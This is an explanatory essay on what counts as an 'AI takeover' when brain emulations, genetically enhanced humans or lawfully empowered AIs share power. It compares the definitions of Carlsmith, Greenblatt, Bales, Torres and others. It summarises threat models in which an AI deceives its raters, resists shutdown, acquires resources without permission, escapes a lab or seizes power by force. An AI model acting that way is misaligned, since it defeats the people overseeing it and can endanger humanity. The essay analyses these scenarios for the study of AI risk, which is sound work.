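# Do digital descendants and enhanced humans count as an AI takeover?

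## What "AI takeover" means, and seven futures that test the definition

An AI takeover is, broadly, an outcome in which AI systems rather than humans hold most or all of the power over civilisation. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI often use the term, and some estimate how likely a takeover is, but they disagree about who has to lose power, and to whom, for the word to apply. The disagreement has little practical effect while humans and AIs are easy to tell apart. It matters in futures where people run copies of their own minds on computers, genetic engineering has changed what people are like, or the law treats AIs as persons.

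In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett described such a future in a comment on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's notes *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*. In Barnett's scenario, society grants AIs legal rights, and humans survive and thrive. But over time the AIs lawfully acquire the vast majority of wealth, political power and social status. They are sentient and extremely competent, and they can hold office and write laws. Nobody enslaves them, and most humans regard them as people, although their goals are mostly strange and alien. Meanwhile, many humans upload their minds into computers, expand their own thinking, and often stop calling themselves human.

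Barnett asked whether this was an AI takeover and, if so, a bad one. He also asked whether the AIs in the story were "aligned", whether its humans were "disempowered", and whether the outcome was good or bad for humanity. He complained that such words mean dramatically different things to different people and that the notes had not defined them precisely. Carlsmith replied with a definition that depends on whether the ruling minds descend from human ones. That December, Barnett (2024) revealed his own sympathies in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which made a case for letting AIs pursue their goals openly under the law.

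The scenario is hard to classify because it has only some of the usual marks of a takeover. Minds with alien goals end up in charge, but nobody breaks the law or uses violence, and people live well. The uploads make it harder still, because humanity's share of power depends on whether they count as human. If they do, that share may be substantial, though Barnett did not specify how much power the uploads hold. If they count as AIs, humanity's share shrinks to whatever the remaining biological people own.

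### A term made for uprisings

The usual meaning of "AI takeover" developed around a much simpler story. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) described it as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma trains a single powerful model, Alex, by having people rate its work on a wide range of tasks. Raters make mistakes, so Alex can sometimes score higher by deceiving them than by doing what they want, and it learns to look safe at all times. Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on scientific research. The copies change the world so fast that humans lose track of what the copies are doing. Alex's best strategy is then to seize permanent control and defend it, by eliminating people if necessary. Cotra assumed for the sake of argument that Magma takes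 only the most obvious precautions and that Alex is strong enough to "kill, enslave, or forcibly subdue all of humanity".

That story clearly describes a takeover, because software that nobody would mistake for a human being wins by deceit and force, and the humans lose everything. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky wrote in the same year about why AIs might "aim" to defeat humanity, which also describes a contest with a loser. But the underlying worry is broader and doesn't require violence. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) cites both writers as part of a discussion that centres on humanity, as a species, losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

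Carlsmith also started from the flagrant cases. In the 2024 notes, he wanted to avoid a bad takeover by misaligned AIs, one flagrantly contrary to human intentions and interests. When he reworked the material in 2025, in an essay also called *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he said he liked the phrase "AI takeover" less than "loss of control" because "takeover" suggested to him a single coordinated effort. He pointed out that many AIs with different motives could "go rogue" separately, keep fighting and trading among themselves, and still end up with all the power, much as humans became the dominant species without any one group planning it. In his sense, an AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or acquiring resources without permission.

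That change of vocabulary excludes voluntary transfers of power. If humans hand power to AIs without manipulation or coercion, and the AIs never go rogue, Carlsmith does not call the result a loss of control, though he grants that it can still be bad. He also describes a range of cases in which AIs do go rogue. At one end, an AI with almost no power escapes from a high-security laboratory and takes over. At the other, AIs go rogue only after people have let them run companies, courts and armies, and perhaps given them legal rights. Until the AIs go rogue, that second world looks much like Barnett's.

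Other writers worry about the slow route for its own sake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. The paper argues that as AIs replace human labour and thinking, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, and tools such as voting and consumer choice weaken, all without an uprising. One reader commenting on Carlsmith's notes went further and called takeover the natural consequence of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This reader wrote that people would exist at such an AI's mercy even if it mostly left them alone, as animals now exist at humanity's. Defined that broadly, takeover includes nearly every future that contains superintelligence, so the word is of little help in telling those futures apart.

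### What counts as human

People can disagree about whether humanity has survived, just as they can about who holds power. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) focused on extinction partly because it seemed concrete and easy to agree on, but they conceded in a passage headed "What constitutes a human?" that even survival is open to dispute. They cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 described people replacing themselves with digital emulations of their own minds, and the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2016 envisioned an economy where human-like emulations do most of the work. Critch and Krueger left open whether humanity would be extinct if emulations kept running after the last biological human was gone. They suspected that the answer made little difference to most current safety research, and added that it could become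 important later.

Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop. They class a prepotent system as misaligned if it brings about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Such a system might make the planet uninhabitable for human bodies but keep billions of emulated people running well. Whether it is misaligned under this definition depends on whether emulations belong to the human species.

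A brain emulation, or upload, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. To make one, engineers would have to scan the brain in great detail, build a computer model of its cells and their connections, and run the model. Nobody has done this for a human. An emulation would start with the memories and character of the original person. But it could run faster than a brain, and people could make many copies of it and edit it, so it might not resemble the original for long.

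Genetic enhancement changes people but keeps them biological. Parents might choose among embryos based on their DNA, or doctors might alter the DNA directly. Changes made in an early embryo can pass to that person's children, so they can accumulate over generations. An enhanced human is a person who has abilities beyond the ordinary human range because of these or other medical or technical methods. Carlsmith groups biological alterations with brain emulations and brain-computer interfaces as forms of "enhanced" human cognition, which might deliver much of what people want from superintelligent AI. He explicitly counts the emulations as humans, not AIs.

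A being has moral status if its interests count morally for their own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, not just its owner, as kicking a car might. Barnett stipulated that the AIs in his scenario are sentient, which on many views is enough for moral status. Whether real AIs have it, or ever will, is an open question. Carlsmith thinks the AIs he writes about might well have it, and he worries that human efforts to control them could then be unjust.

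A misaligned AI has aims that conflict with what its developers intended. It need not be malicious. Alex, the hypothetical AI in Cotra's scenario, goes wrong because its raters reward the appearance of good work. A misaligned AI need not break the law either; it could have aims that no developer wanted and still respect property and pay its taxes. An AI can also be catastrophic without being misaligned in this sense. In Carlsmith's example, a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world, and the AI does what the cult intended.

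### Three ways to lose power

"Disempowered", the other word that troubled Barnett, also has several meanings. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, takes a takeover to involve AIs actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He thinks the literature has focused on whether AIs would gain power and neglected whether humans would lose it as a result. To examine that question, Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss, which he calls domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

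Domination is illegitimate power over others, such as AIs would have if they forced people to work for them. One party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do things that the other would not otherwise do. Such power is not always harmful. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them.

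It is less clear whether paid work for an AI counts as domination. On one view that Bales discusses, power over a person is domination unless the holder uses it in order to benefit that person, and an AI that hires people purely for its own ends would not meet that condition. On another view, the power is not domination as long as the person does benefit, whatever the holder's aim. Some philosophers also hold that the ability to control people amounts to domination even if it is never used, which would mean AIs might dominate humans without giving any orders.

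Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that matter to them. It can happen without anyone controlling them. For example, if AIs took nearly all the land, energy and raw materials for their own projects, people could lose the means to live decently.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the course of civilisation as a whole. In Bales's example, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society here, while AIs control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People have good lives and govern themselves locally, but they have no say in most of what happens. The standard applies to humans as a group, so if a single human dictator sets the direction of civilisation, humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, even though other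 people may have no voice.

Bales uses these distinctions to argue that AIs can gain the power to do things without humans losing any. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients who recover. Humans must lose power only if AIs gain it by dominating them, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. The standard reason for expecting AIs to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, and this is a claim about the power to do things. An AI could get richer by inventing a mining technique that increases the supply for everyone, or by theft. Showing that humans would lose out therefore requires further premises about what the AIs want and how they pursue it. Bales puts particular weight on whether their goals are so broad in time and scale that more resources are always useful. He regards the case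 for expecting such AIs as speculative.

Barnett's question about disempowerment therefore has more than one answer. The humans in his scenario can still build good lives, so they are not incapacitated. They have lost most of their influence over civilisation, at least if the uploads do not count as human or hold little power. Whether the AIs dominate them depends on whether the AIs' power is legitimate, and acquiring it lawfully may or may not make it so.

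Bales mentions a similar case in a footnote, a mixed civilisation where AIs exert most of the control. He writes that humanity's disenfranchisement might be just if the AIs had moral status and had more influence because there were more of them. He adds that this would not mean people still deciding whether to create those AIs should want that outcome. He also says that what to call the galaxy case is hard to separate from whether it is bad. The worse the loss of influence seems, the more reasonable it is to call it disempowerment. If he is right, two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether to call it disempowerment.

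### Seven test futures

The imagined futures below differ in who ends up with power, how they got it and what they care about. None is a forecast.

*Armed seizure* is the classic case, modeled on Cotra's story. Misaligned AIs take all power by force, and humans lose all say in what happens next and possibly their lives.

*Lawful AI majority* fills in one detail that Barnett's scenario leaves open. AIs that do not derive from human minds, and whose aims humans find alien, legally acquire most of the wealth and public offices. People live well, some of them as uploads, but humans and uploads together have only a minor share of the power.

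In *emulation majority*, many people upload their minds. The emulations copy themselves, work faster than anyone with a body can, and peacefully come to hold most of the power. Biological humans still exist but matter much less than before.

In *Engineered successors*, which involves no digital minds, parents choose genetic changes for their children, those children do the same for theirs, and after many generations no unmodified people remain. The people who then run the world may differ greatly from present humans in body and mind, though an unbroken line of parents and children connects the two groups.

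In *Kind AI government*, AIs that care about humans hold all the power, which they acquired lawfully. People are safe and prosperous but make no important decisions about the direction of civilisation. This future resembles the "benevolent dictator" scenario in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises that scenario and eleven others from the book.

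In *chosen ending*, humans decide to have no more children and to leave the world to AIs that share their values. They are well informed and nobody forces them. Critch and Krueger mention a similar case, "willful" extinction, in which humanity could prevent its own end at every point but never does. Their category is broader because it includes cases where people fail to prevent extinction without choosing it.

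In *Emulation coup*, a few emulations, whose minds derive from particular human beings, seize power by force and rule over everyone else, both biological and digital. Bales mentions a similar danger, in which a group of humans uses AI systems to seize power from all other humans, and distinguishes it from AI takeover.

Some of these futures are similar enough that accepting one and rejecting the other shows a good deal about which features matter to a person. In both emulation majority and emulation coup, the powerful minds come from humans, but they gain their position peacefully in the first and by force in the second. Lawful AI majority and emulation majority are both peaceful and differ mainly in where the ruling minds came from. Kind AI government differs from lawful AI majority mainly in what the AIs care about, although it also gives them more complete control.

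People who dispute the definition of takeover rely on one or more of four tests. The biology test is whether biological humans still hold power. The descent test is whether the ruling minds derive from human ones. The process test is whether power changed hands lawfully and with consent or by force and deceit. The value test concerns what the new rulers care about and how good the resulting lives and world are, whoever is in charge. These tests can conflict. In the emulation coup scenario, the rulers descend from humans but took power by force, so anyone who uses both the descent and process tests has to decide which fact counts for more.

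## The view that only biological humans count

The strictest position on succession relies on the biology test alone. It holds that humanity has lost its future if biological humans no longer exist or no longer govern, no matter who has replaced them. The position combines ideas from philosophers who write about human extinction and from lawyers and ethicists who write about genetic enhancement, none of whom offered it as a definition of AI takeover.

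The closest published definition comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, an article about what would be lost in human extinction. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity would be over if uploads or AIs replaced everybody, even if the machines made discoveries, wrote music and enjoyed themselves as much as people had. Human bodies alone aren't enough, so humanity would also be over if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, even though *Homo sapiens* would survive. She reaches the same conclusion about a world where every life is wretched, and about a handful of survivors who can feed themselves but never rebuild.

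Finneron-Burns admits that anyone who insists on bodies has to explain what is special about them. Her answer borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to humans. Whether humans or robots do the thinking and make the art makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it can matter to humans because they feel kinship with their own kind. This defence of partiality works only for people who feel closer to beings with bodies like theirs than to beings with minds like theirs. Someone whose dead sister lives on as an emulation may feel more kinship with her than with any living stranger.

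### A species that ends and a species that changes

A species can die out without descendants, as the dodo did. It can also disappear without anyone having to die early, if its descendants change so much over the generations that biologists give them a new name. Some biologists call this second case pseudoextinction.

The philosopher and historian Émile Torres (2023) distinguishes at least six types of human extinction in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* and thinks three of them matter for the debate about AI. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. Final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction means that it has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres classes a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills everyone and turns the planet into paperclips as terminal but not final extinction,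 because the AI itself would be the successor. It would also be normative extinction for anyone who thinks a future of paperclip-making is worthless.

In the engineered successors scenario, unmodified people are gone but have left heirs. If those heirs belong to a new species, this is terminal extinction without final extinction. Torres describes nearly the same future, except that the change takes one or two generations. In the emulation majority scenario, biological humans are still alive, so neither kind of extinction has happened. A strict defender of the biology test can count that future as a loss only because biological humans no longer govern.

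These terms help explain how people can agree that human extinction must be avoided but want opposite things. According to Finneron-Burns, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) surveys threats to humanity's long-term future, would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Both can oppose human extinction and still accept terminal extinction in some circumstances. For that reason, Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker explains it.

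Torres (2025) attacked the broad definition more sharply in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, published on the website Tech Policy Press, calling it a linguistic trick. Torres uses "digital eugenics" to mean plans to abandon biology, either by uploading human minds or by building independent AIs to replace them. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, and Torres says transhumanists want a whole new species to dominate instead. Torres also condemns biological versions of the plan. The investor Peter Thiel told the *New York Times* that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program, but Torres includes him because he also wants to transform people into something fundamentally different.

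The charge of trickery seems too strong for Bostrom and Ord, who both published their definitions. It is stronger against short public texts that leave the word undefined. Torres's example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". Several heads of AI companies signed it. Torres accepts that some signatories don't share the outlook.

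Torres also predicts that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world that posthumans ran. In the 2023 essay, Torres is less definite and allows that posthumans might keep people in pens or as pets. Torres doesn't argue for either outcome at length. But the prediction matters to the biology test because it gives even someone who cares only about survival a reason to worry about who governs.

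Torres's own ethics support the test less than this language suggests. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) separates the process of Going Extinct from the resulting condition of Being Extinct, and holds an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. On this view, extinction would not be bad if it happened because people everywhere freely chose not to have children. Finneron-Burns, in earlier work that Torres quotes, used a different moral theory to reach the similar conclusion that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now alive.

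So both writers could regard a chosen ending as the end of humanity and still find nothing wrong with it. Other philosophers hold "further-loss views", on which Being Extinct is bad in itself, often because good lives would never be lived and projects would be left unfinished. These views give the biology test little support, since emulations might live good lives and finish the projects. To show that losing biological humans in particular would be a catastrophe, a defender of the test needs either Finneron-Burns's appeal to kinship or an argument that sharing a world with successors is dangerous.

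### Human rights and the fear of a divided species

Annas, Andrews and Isasi, three lawyers who specialise in health and biotechnology, argue in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) that human rights rest on everyone belonging to one species, so a technology that could split the species threatens the foundation of those rights. They drafted a "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species", which would require member states to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm that carried deliberate heritable changes. States would have to pass criminal laws if necessary and could not exempt themselves from individual clauses.

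The preamble warns that creating a new human species or subspecies "could easily lead to genocide or slavery". Annas and colleagues argue that parents who could clone would soon want improved children, and that if the improvements worked, a new species would eventually emerge. Its members would probably see unmodified people as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter. Unmodified people, seeing the threat, might try to kill them first. The lawyers therefore describe species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction.

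Much of this is speculation. Annas and colleagues take their picture of a split from the biologist Lee Silver, who expected market demand to divide people into the "GenRich" and the "naturals", and they also cite novels by Nancy Kress. The fear has some historical support, since people have often enslaved or killed those they considered inferior. But the victims and perpetrators belonged to the same species, so shared biology gave the victims little protection. Annas and colleagues can reply that the modern idea of universal human rights arose partly in response to such crimes, and that it would be much harder to defend without a common humanity to appeal to.

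The argument also depends on two groups living side by side. In the engineered successors scenario, no unmodified people remain by the end, so the danger comes in earlier generations, when some parents can afford modifications and others can't. If everyone changed at the same pace, there would be no rival group to fear. Annas and colleagues dismiss equal access as "pie in the sky" when, they say, fewer than a tenth of people can get contemporary medical care. They wrote only about cloning and genetic modification, but their reasoning extends naturally to the emulation majority scenario, where emulations and biological humans coexist.

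They don't rule out change forever. They think a body that represents everyone on Earth should decide whether to allow it, and they concede that cloning might save the species if a catastrophe made everybody sterile. Their treaty is therefore partly about who gets to decide, which a purely biological test doesn't address.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made a related case in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He argued that equal rights depend on human nature, which he defined as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come from its genes. He thought all people share an essential quality that entitles them to respect, which he called "Factor X". He located it in the way reason, language, emotion and other capacities combine in a whole human being, rather than in any one of them. If engineers changed that whole for some people, nobody could be sure that the old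 claim to equality still held. Fukuyama wanted governments to permit treatments for disease and restrict enhancement. However, no one can tell which alteration would destroy Factor X, which could be a reason either to alter nothing or to doubt that Factor X exists.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguished acceptable from unacceptable enhancement by the size of the change. He had earlier defended parents' freedom to choose some of their children's traits, and he still accepted moderate enhancement. He rejected radical enhancement, which he defined as raising important human abilities to "levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings" (quoted in Rueda, *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, 2022). His main reason was that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for humans but might have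 no value for a different kind of being. A radically enhanced person might therefore gain a great deal by posthuman standards while losing most of what had made life worth living by human standards.

Agar's line is useful for one person considering one procedure, but much less useful for engineered successors. Each generation might be only moderately different from its parents, so no parents would have chosen anything that Agar would have to reject. The last generation would still be radically different from the first.

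### Blurred boundaries, evolution and cures

Any test based on species membership faces the same difficulty. Rueda notes that biologists and philosophers dispute what a species is, but finds three features that most accounts share: common ancestry, similar genomes and the potential to interbreed. The last generation in a line of engineered successors would have human ancestry, but their genomes may have changed a great deal, especially if engineers inserted genes from other animals. Each generation could presumably have children with the one before it, but the last might not be able to have children with people like us. The word "human" is also ambiguous. Finneron-Burns uses it for *Homo sapiens*, but notes that scientifically it covers the whole genus *Homo*, so a new species of *Homo* would still be human in that sense.

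A defender can reply that vague categories still have clear cases. No one can say exactly when a child becomes an adult, but a forty-year-old is an adult. An emulation has no cells and no genome, so it falls outside *Homo sapiens* on every account Rueda mentions. The vagueness therefore makes the biology test seriously difficult to apply to engineered successors, but it hardly affects how the test applies to an emulation majority.

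Evolution raises a different objection. Rueda quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan's remark that the only reliable prediction about evolution is that all species eventually go extinct. If *Homo sapiens* evolved naturally into another species over a million years, humanity's future would count as lost under the strict test. That seems odd, since each generation would be the children of the one before. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom, who sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value".

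A defender of this view could accept the result and call natural evolution a loss for which nobody is to blame. Or they could limit the test to deliberate change, since nobody directs natural selection and Annas and colleagues object above all to a few people redesigning everyone. The test would then no longer be purely biological, because two populations with identical genomes would get different verdicts if one arose by natural selection and the other by deliberate change. If the defender instead excuses any species that changes gradually into another, they must also excuse engineered successors, at least when the engineering is gradual.

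The treaty proposed by Annas and colleagues also seems to ban cures. *Heritable human genome editing*, an article on human rights law, gives the example of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease caused by a defect in a gene called SMN1, and explains that doctors can already deliver a working copy of the gene to a patient's nerve cells. Replacing the faulty gene in sperm before fertilisation would be heritable editing, and the treaty makes no exception for it. Annas and colleagues would point to the risks, since genes interact in ways that are hard to predict and any mistake could pass to later generations. Many couples can also avoid such diseases by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. The objection is much weaker against the biology test itself, because a child with a repaired SMN1 gene would be as human as anyone else by all of Rueda's criteria. A person could therefore accept the test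 and still reject the ban.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord set out a more general challenge in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suspected that much opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Their test applies to any trait that can go up or down, such as intelligence. If someone thinks that raising average intelligence would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be bad too. Most people say yes, which commits them to the view that intelligence happens to be at or near its best possible level. If they can't explain why it would be, there is reason to suspect bias.

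There are legitimate explanations. Natural selection may have struck a balance that a crude intervention would upset, or the transition may be too costly or dangerous. To address worries about the transition, Bostrom and Ord added a second thought experiment. A chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and society uses gene therapy to raise intelligence just enough to cancel the effect. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and people gradually become cleverer than ever. Someone who thinks society shouldn't then bring them back down has apparently accepted the higher level, and needs some other reason for having opposed it before.

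The reversal test seriously challenges anyone who treats present human traits as ideal. Annas and colleagues have a recognised kind of answer, because their main concern is a violent transition, but that answer fails if everyone can have the enhancement. The test is less effective against Finneron-Burns's argument, which appeals to kinship in the same way that people might object to strangers replacing their family without believing that their family is the best possible one. The test also barely applies to an emulation majority as such, because biological and digital are not points on a scale along which one could ask about moving the other way.

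### Enhanced humans as a defence against AI

Some people who expect AI takeover want human enhancement to prevent it. Carlsmith's suggestion about enhanced human cognition is one version of this idea. In an older version, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that people may need moral enhancement to survive their own technology. Rueda cites them for the point that enhancement could help prevent human extinction as well as cause it.

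Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and have suggested using the time to make people smarter. They think today's researchers are not good enough to align a superintelligent system on the first serious attempt, but that substantially more intelligent people might be. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the institute, compared possible methods, from brain implants to brain emulation, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), and favoured genetic methods that act before birth.

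The plan's obvious weakness is that AI companies and governments would have to hold back for decades, since a child conceived in late 2026 would not turn twenty until 2047. Cleverer people would also not automatically be more careful, and some of them might build dangerous AI sooner. Supporters can answer that a halt is unlikely to end well without a plan for using the extra time.

Under this proposal, modest enhancement would leave human beings in charge, as the biology test requires. But if the problem required people far beyond the present human range, the people enhanced to solve it might be the new species that Annas and colleagues feared. Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement would then matter a great deal to defenders of the test, but those relying on the enhanced people could have trouble enforcing it.

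### How close the technology is

Embryo selection is much further along than editing. Fertility clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases and abnormal chromosomes. By 2025, American companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were also selling predictions of traits that depend on thousands of genetic variants, including intelligence. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. Herasight has since claimed larger gains. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 against offering this kind of screening to patients. Selection is limited to combinations of genes that the parents already carry.

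Gene editing can introduce changes that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. That same year an American start-up, Preventive, said it had raised about $30 million to study whether it could be made safe. Also in 2025, a *Nature* paper by Peter Visscher and colleagues reported predictions that editing many variants at once in human embryos would become feasible within three decades.

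The law mostly opposes altering the genes of future generations, though the treaty that Annas and colleagues wanted does not exist. Even a narrower French and German proposal to ban human cloning stalled at the United Nations in November 2003, when a committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks until late 2005, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). At the national level, the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counted more than 50 countries whose laws or regulations restrict heritable genetic changes, 29 of them parties to the Oviedo Convention, a binding European treaty.

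Neither technology is close to producing a new species. For engineered successors to emerge, large heritable changes would have to spread through the whole population and accumulate over many generations. At 25 years per generation, even a dozen generations would take three centuries.

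## The view that minds descended from humans count and other AIs do not

Someone can fear AI takeover without minding the loss of biological humans. On this view, a person who moves from a brain to a computer, becoming an emulation, is still one of us, and a world run by such people is still a human world. The descent test is whether power stays with humans or with minds derived from them. Joe Carlsmith built this test into an explicit definition of takeover in his 2024 reply to Barnett. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did the same in 2025. They agree about emulations, but they set very different thresholds for how much power the AIs must hold, and only Greenblatt's definition depends on how the AIs got it.

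### Carlsmith's definition

In his reply, Carlsmith defined AI takeover as any scenario in which AIs that aren't "directly descended from human minds" end up with most of the power or resources. Under his definition, brain emulations, for example, don't count towards the AIs' share. He added that an outcome in which humans keep only a small amount of power can still be a takeover, even if it is pretty great by ordinary human standards.

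He wrote "any scenario", so the method doesn't matter. AIs that end up with most of the power have taken over, whether they won elections or a war. An AI government is therefore a takeover even if it is kind and its citizens live well.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but Carlsmith doesn't say how to measure it, and one group can hold most of the power while another holds most of the resources. In Bales's example, AIs control the galaxy beyond Earth. They clearly have most of the resources, so a takeover has happened, though people on Earth might hardly notice it. It is harder to classify a world where AIs own most of the wealth but human voters still control the armies and parliaments.

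"Directly descended" is vaguer. An emulation that engineers make from a brain scan clearly qualifies. A language model trained on human writing has learned a great deal from human minds, but it presumably doesn't qualify, because if it did, the definition would exempt most current AI systems. A child of two emulations is a less clear case. If its mind blends theirs, it has human ancestry on both sides, but it was never a biological person. It would be odd to call such a child an AI and its parents human, so later generations probably have to count as descended too.

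Carlsmith then defined a *bad* takeover as one where the AIs take over by a method that strongly violates current human cooperative norms, such as breaking laws or using violence, or where the future ends up with very little value, or both. He suggested calling the first kind "uncooperative takeovers" and the second "bad-future takeovers." He thought it was acceptable to lump them together because people want to avoid both.

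To apply this definition to Barnett's scenario, Carlsmith wanted to know how much power the uploads held and whether, in his considered view, the AIs' strange goals would produce a future of very low value. He thought Barnett meant that the AIs without human ancestry held most of the power. In that case, he would call the outcome a takeover and say that humans had been disempowered. Whether the takeover was bad depended partly on the AIs' goals. If those goals led to a nearly worthless future, he would call the takeover bad and the AIs misaligned, even though they had obeyed the law throughout. He would call the same peaceful AIs aligned if the future was valuable.

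Calling an AI misaligned because it lawfully pursues goals that its critics find worthless is odd, and Carlsmith seems to have felt this. He said he could see a case for reserving "misaligned" for AIs that seek power uncooperatively, and that Barnett's comments were pushing him "a bit" towards focusing on uncooperative takeovers in general. With that change, no one would need to judge the AIs' goals, and Barnett's scenario would be a takeover that wasn't bad.

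Carlsmith's 2025 essay moved further in this direction by excluding voluntary transfers of power from "loss of control". In it, he complains that researchers have too often confused the problem of stopping AIs from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of making sure things go well if AIs have power anyway. A lawful AI majority is therefore a takeover in his 2024 terms but not a loss of control in his 2025 terms, as long as the AIs never go rogue.

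### Greenblatt's definition

Ryan Greenblatt (2025) defines takeover much more narrowly in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. "Misaligned" here means that the AIs egregiously go against their developer's intentions and that no other group of humans controls them, so if thieves stole an AI and conquered the world with it, the thieves would have taken over, not the AI. "All power" means all the power of civilisations that began on Earth, so AIs could meet the definition even if powerful aliens existed elsewhere.

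Greenblatt then excludes cases where AIs acquire their power through payment or trade with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. Lawful AI majority is probably not a takeover by this standard, since its AIs earn their wealth and win their offices legally. But AIs that gained power through promises they later broke could still count as a takeover.

Greenblatt also leaves out any outcome in which "digital post-humans", such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable fraction of the power. He needs this exclusion only because a reader might otherwise count emulations as AIs and add the two shares together. If the two are counted separately, AIs can't hold effectively all the power when emulations hold an appreciable fraction. Greenblatt is in effect counting an emulation's power as power the AIs don't have. His phrase is looser than Carlsmith's, because "post-human" could cover minds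 that have changed a great deal since they were human.

Greenblatt was estimating how many people would die in a takeover, so he also had to decide whether becoming software counts as dying. In his footnotes, the answer depends on what the person wants. An upload counts as a death only if the person didn't consent to it and wouldn't accept it on reflection, for instance because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, Greenblatt would also count that as killing them, even if their bodies were undamaged.

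Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of every human in the universe within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed decision to stop existing when they could have carried on, or if they knowingly modify themselves into "very inhuman beings". Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended in both cases. She would say the same if every person had happily become an upload, whereas Greenblatt would say that nobody had died.

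These footnotes matter in practice because uploads take few resources to keep. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources of an AI that controlled space, and that keeping people alive only as uploads might take something like a trillionth. An AI that cared very slightly about humans might therefore scan everybody's brain and then use the planet for something else. If the people accepted this, they would have survived, but it would still be a takeover, since they would have no power. Under his definition, emulations affect whether a takeover has happened only if they hold a share of power.

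### Ninety per cent and ten per cent

Suppose that misaligned AIs seize 90 per cent of all power by force, emulations of human beings hold the other 10 per cent, and biological humans hold none. This is a takeover under the wording of Carlsmith's reply, and a bad one because the AIs used force. It is not a takeover under Greenblatt's wording if 10 per cent is "appreciable", a word he doesn't define.

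Greenblatt and Carlsmith disagree about the threshold rather than how much emulations matter, since their verdicts stay the same if biological humans hold the 10 per cent instead. The shares vary across the table, but in every case any AIs with power are misaligned and took it by force.

| Other AIs | Emulations | Biological humans | Carlsmith's 2024 reply | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | Takeover | Not a takeover, if 10% is appreciable |
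| 90% | 0% | 10% | Takeover | Not a takeover, if 90% is less than "effectively all" |
| 40% | 55% | 5% | Not a takeover | Not a takeover |
| 0% | 99% | 1% | Not a takeover | Not a takeover |
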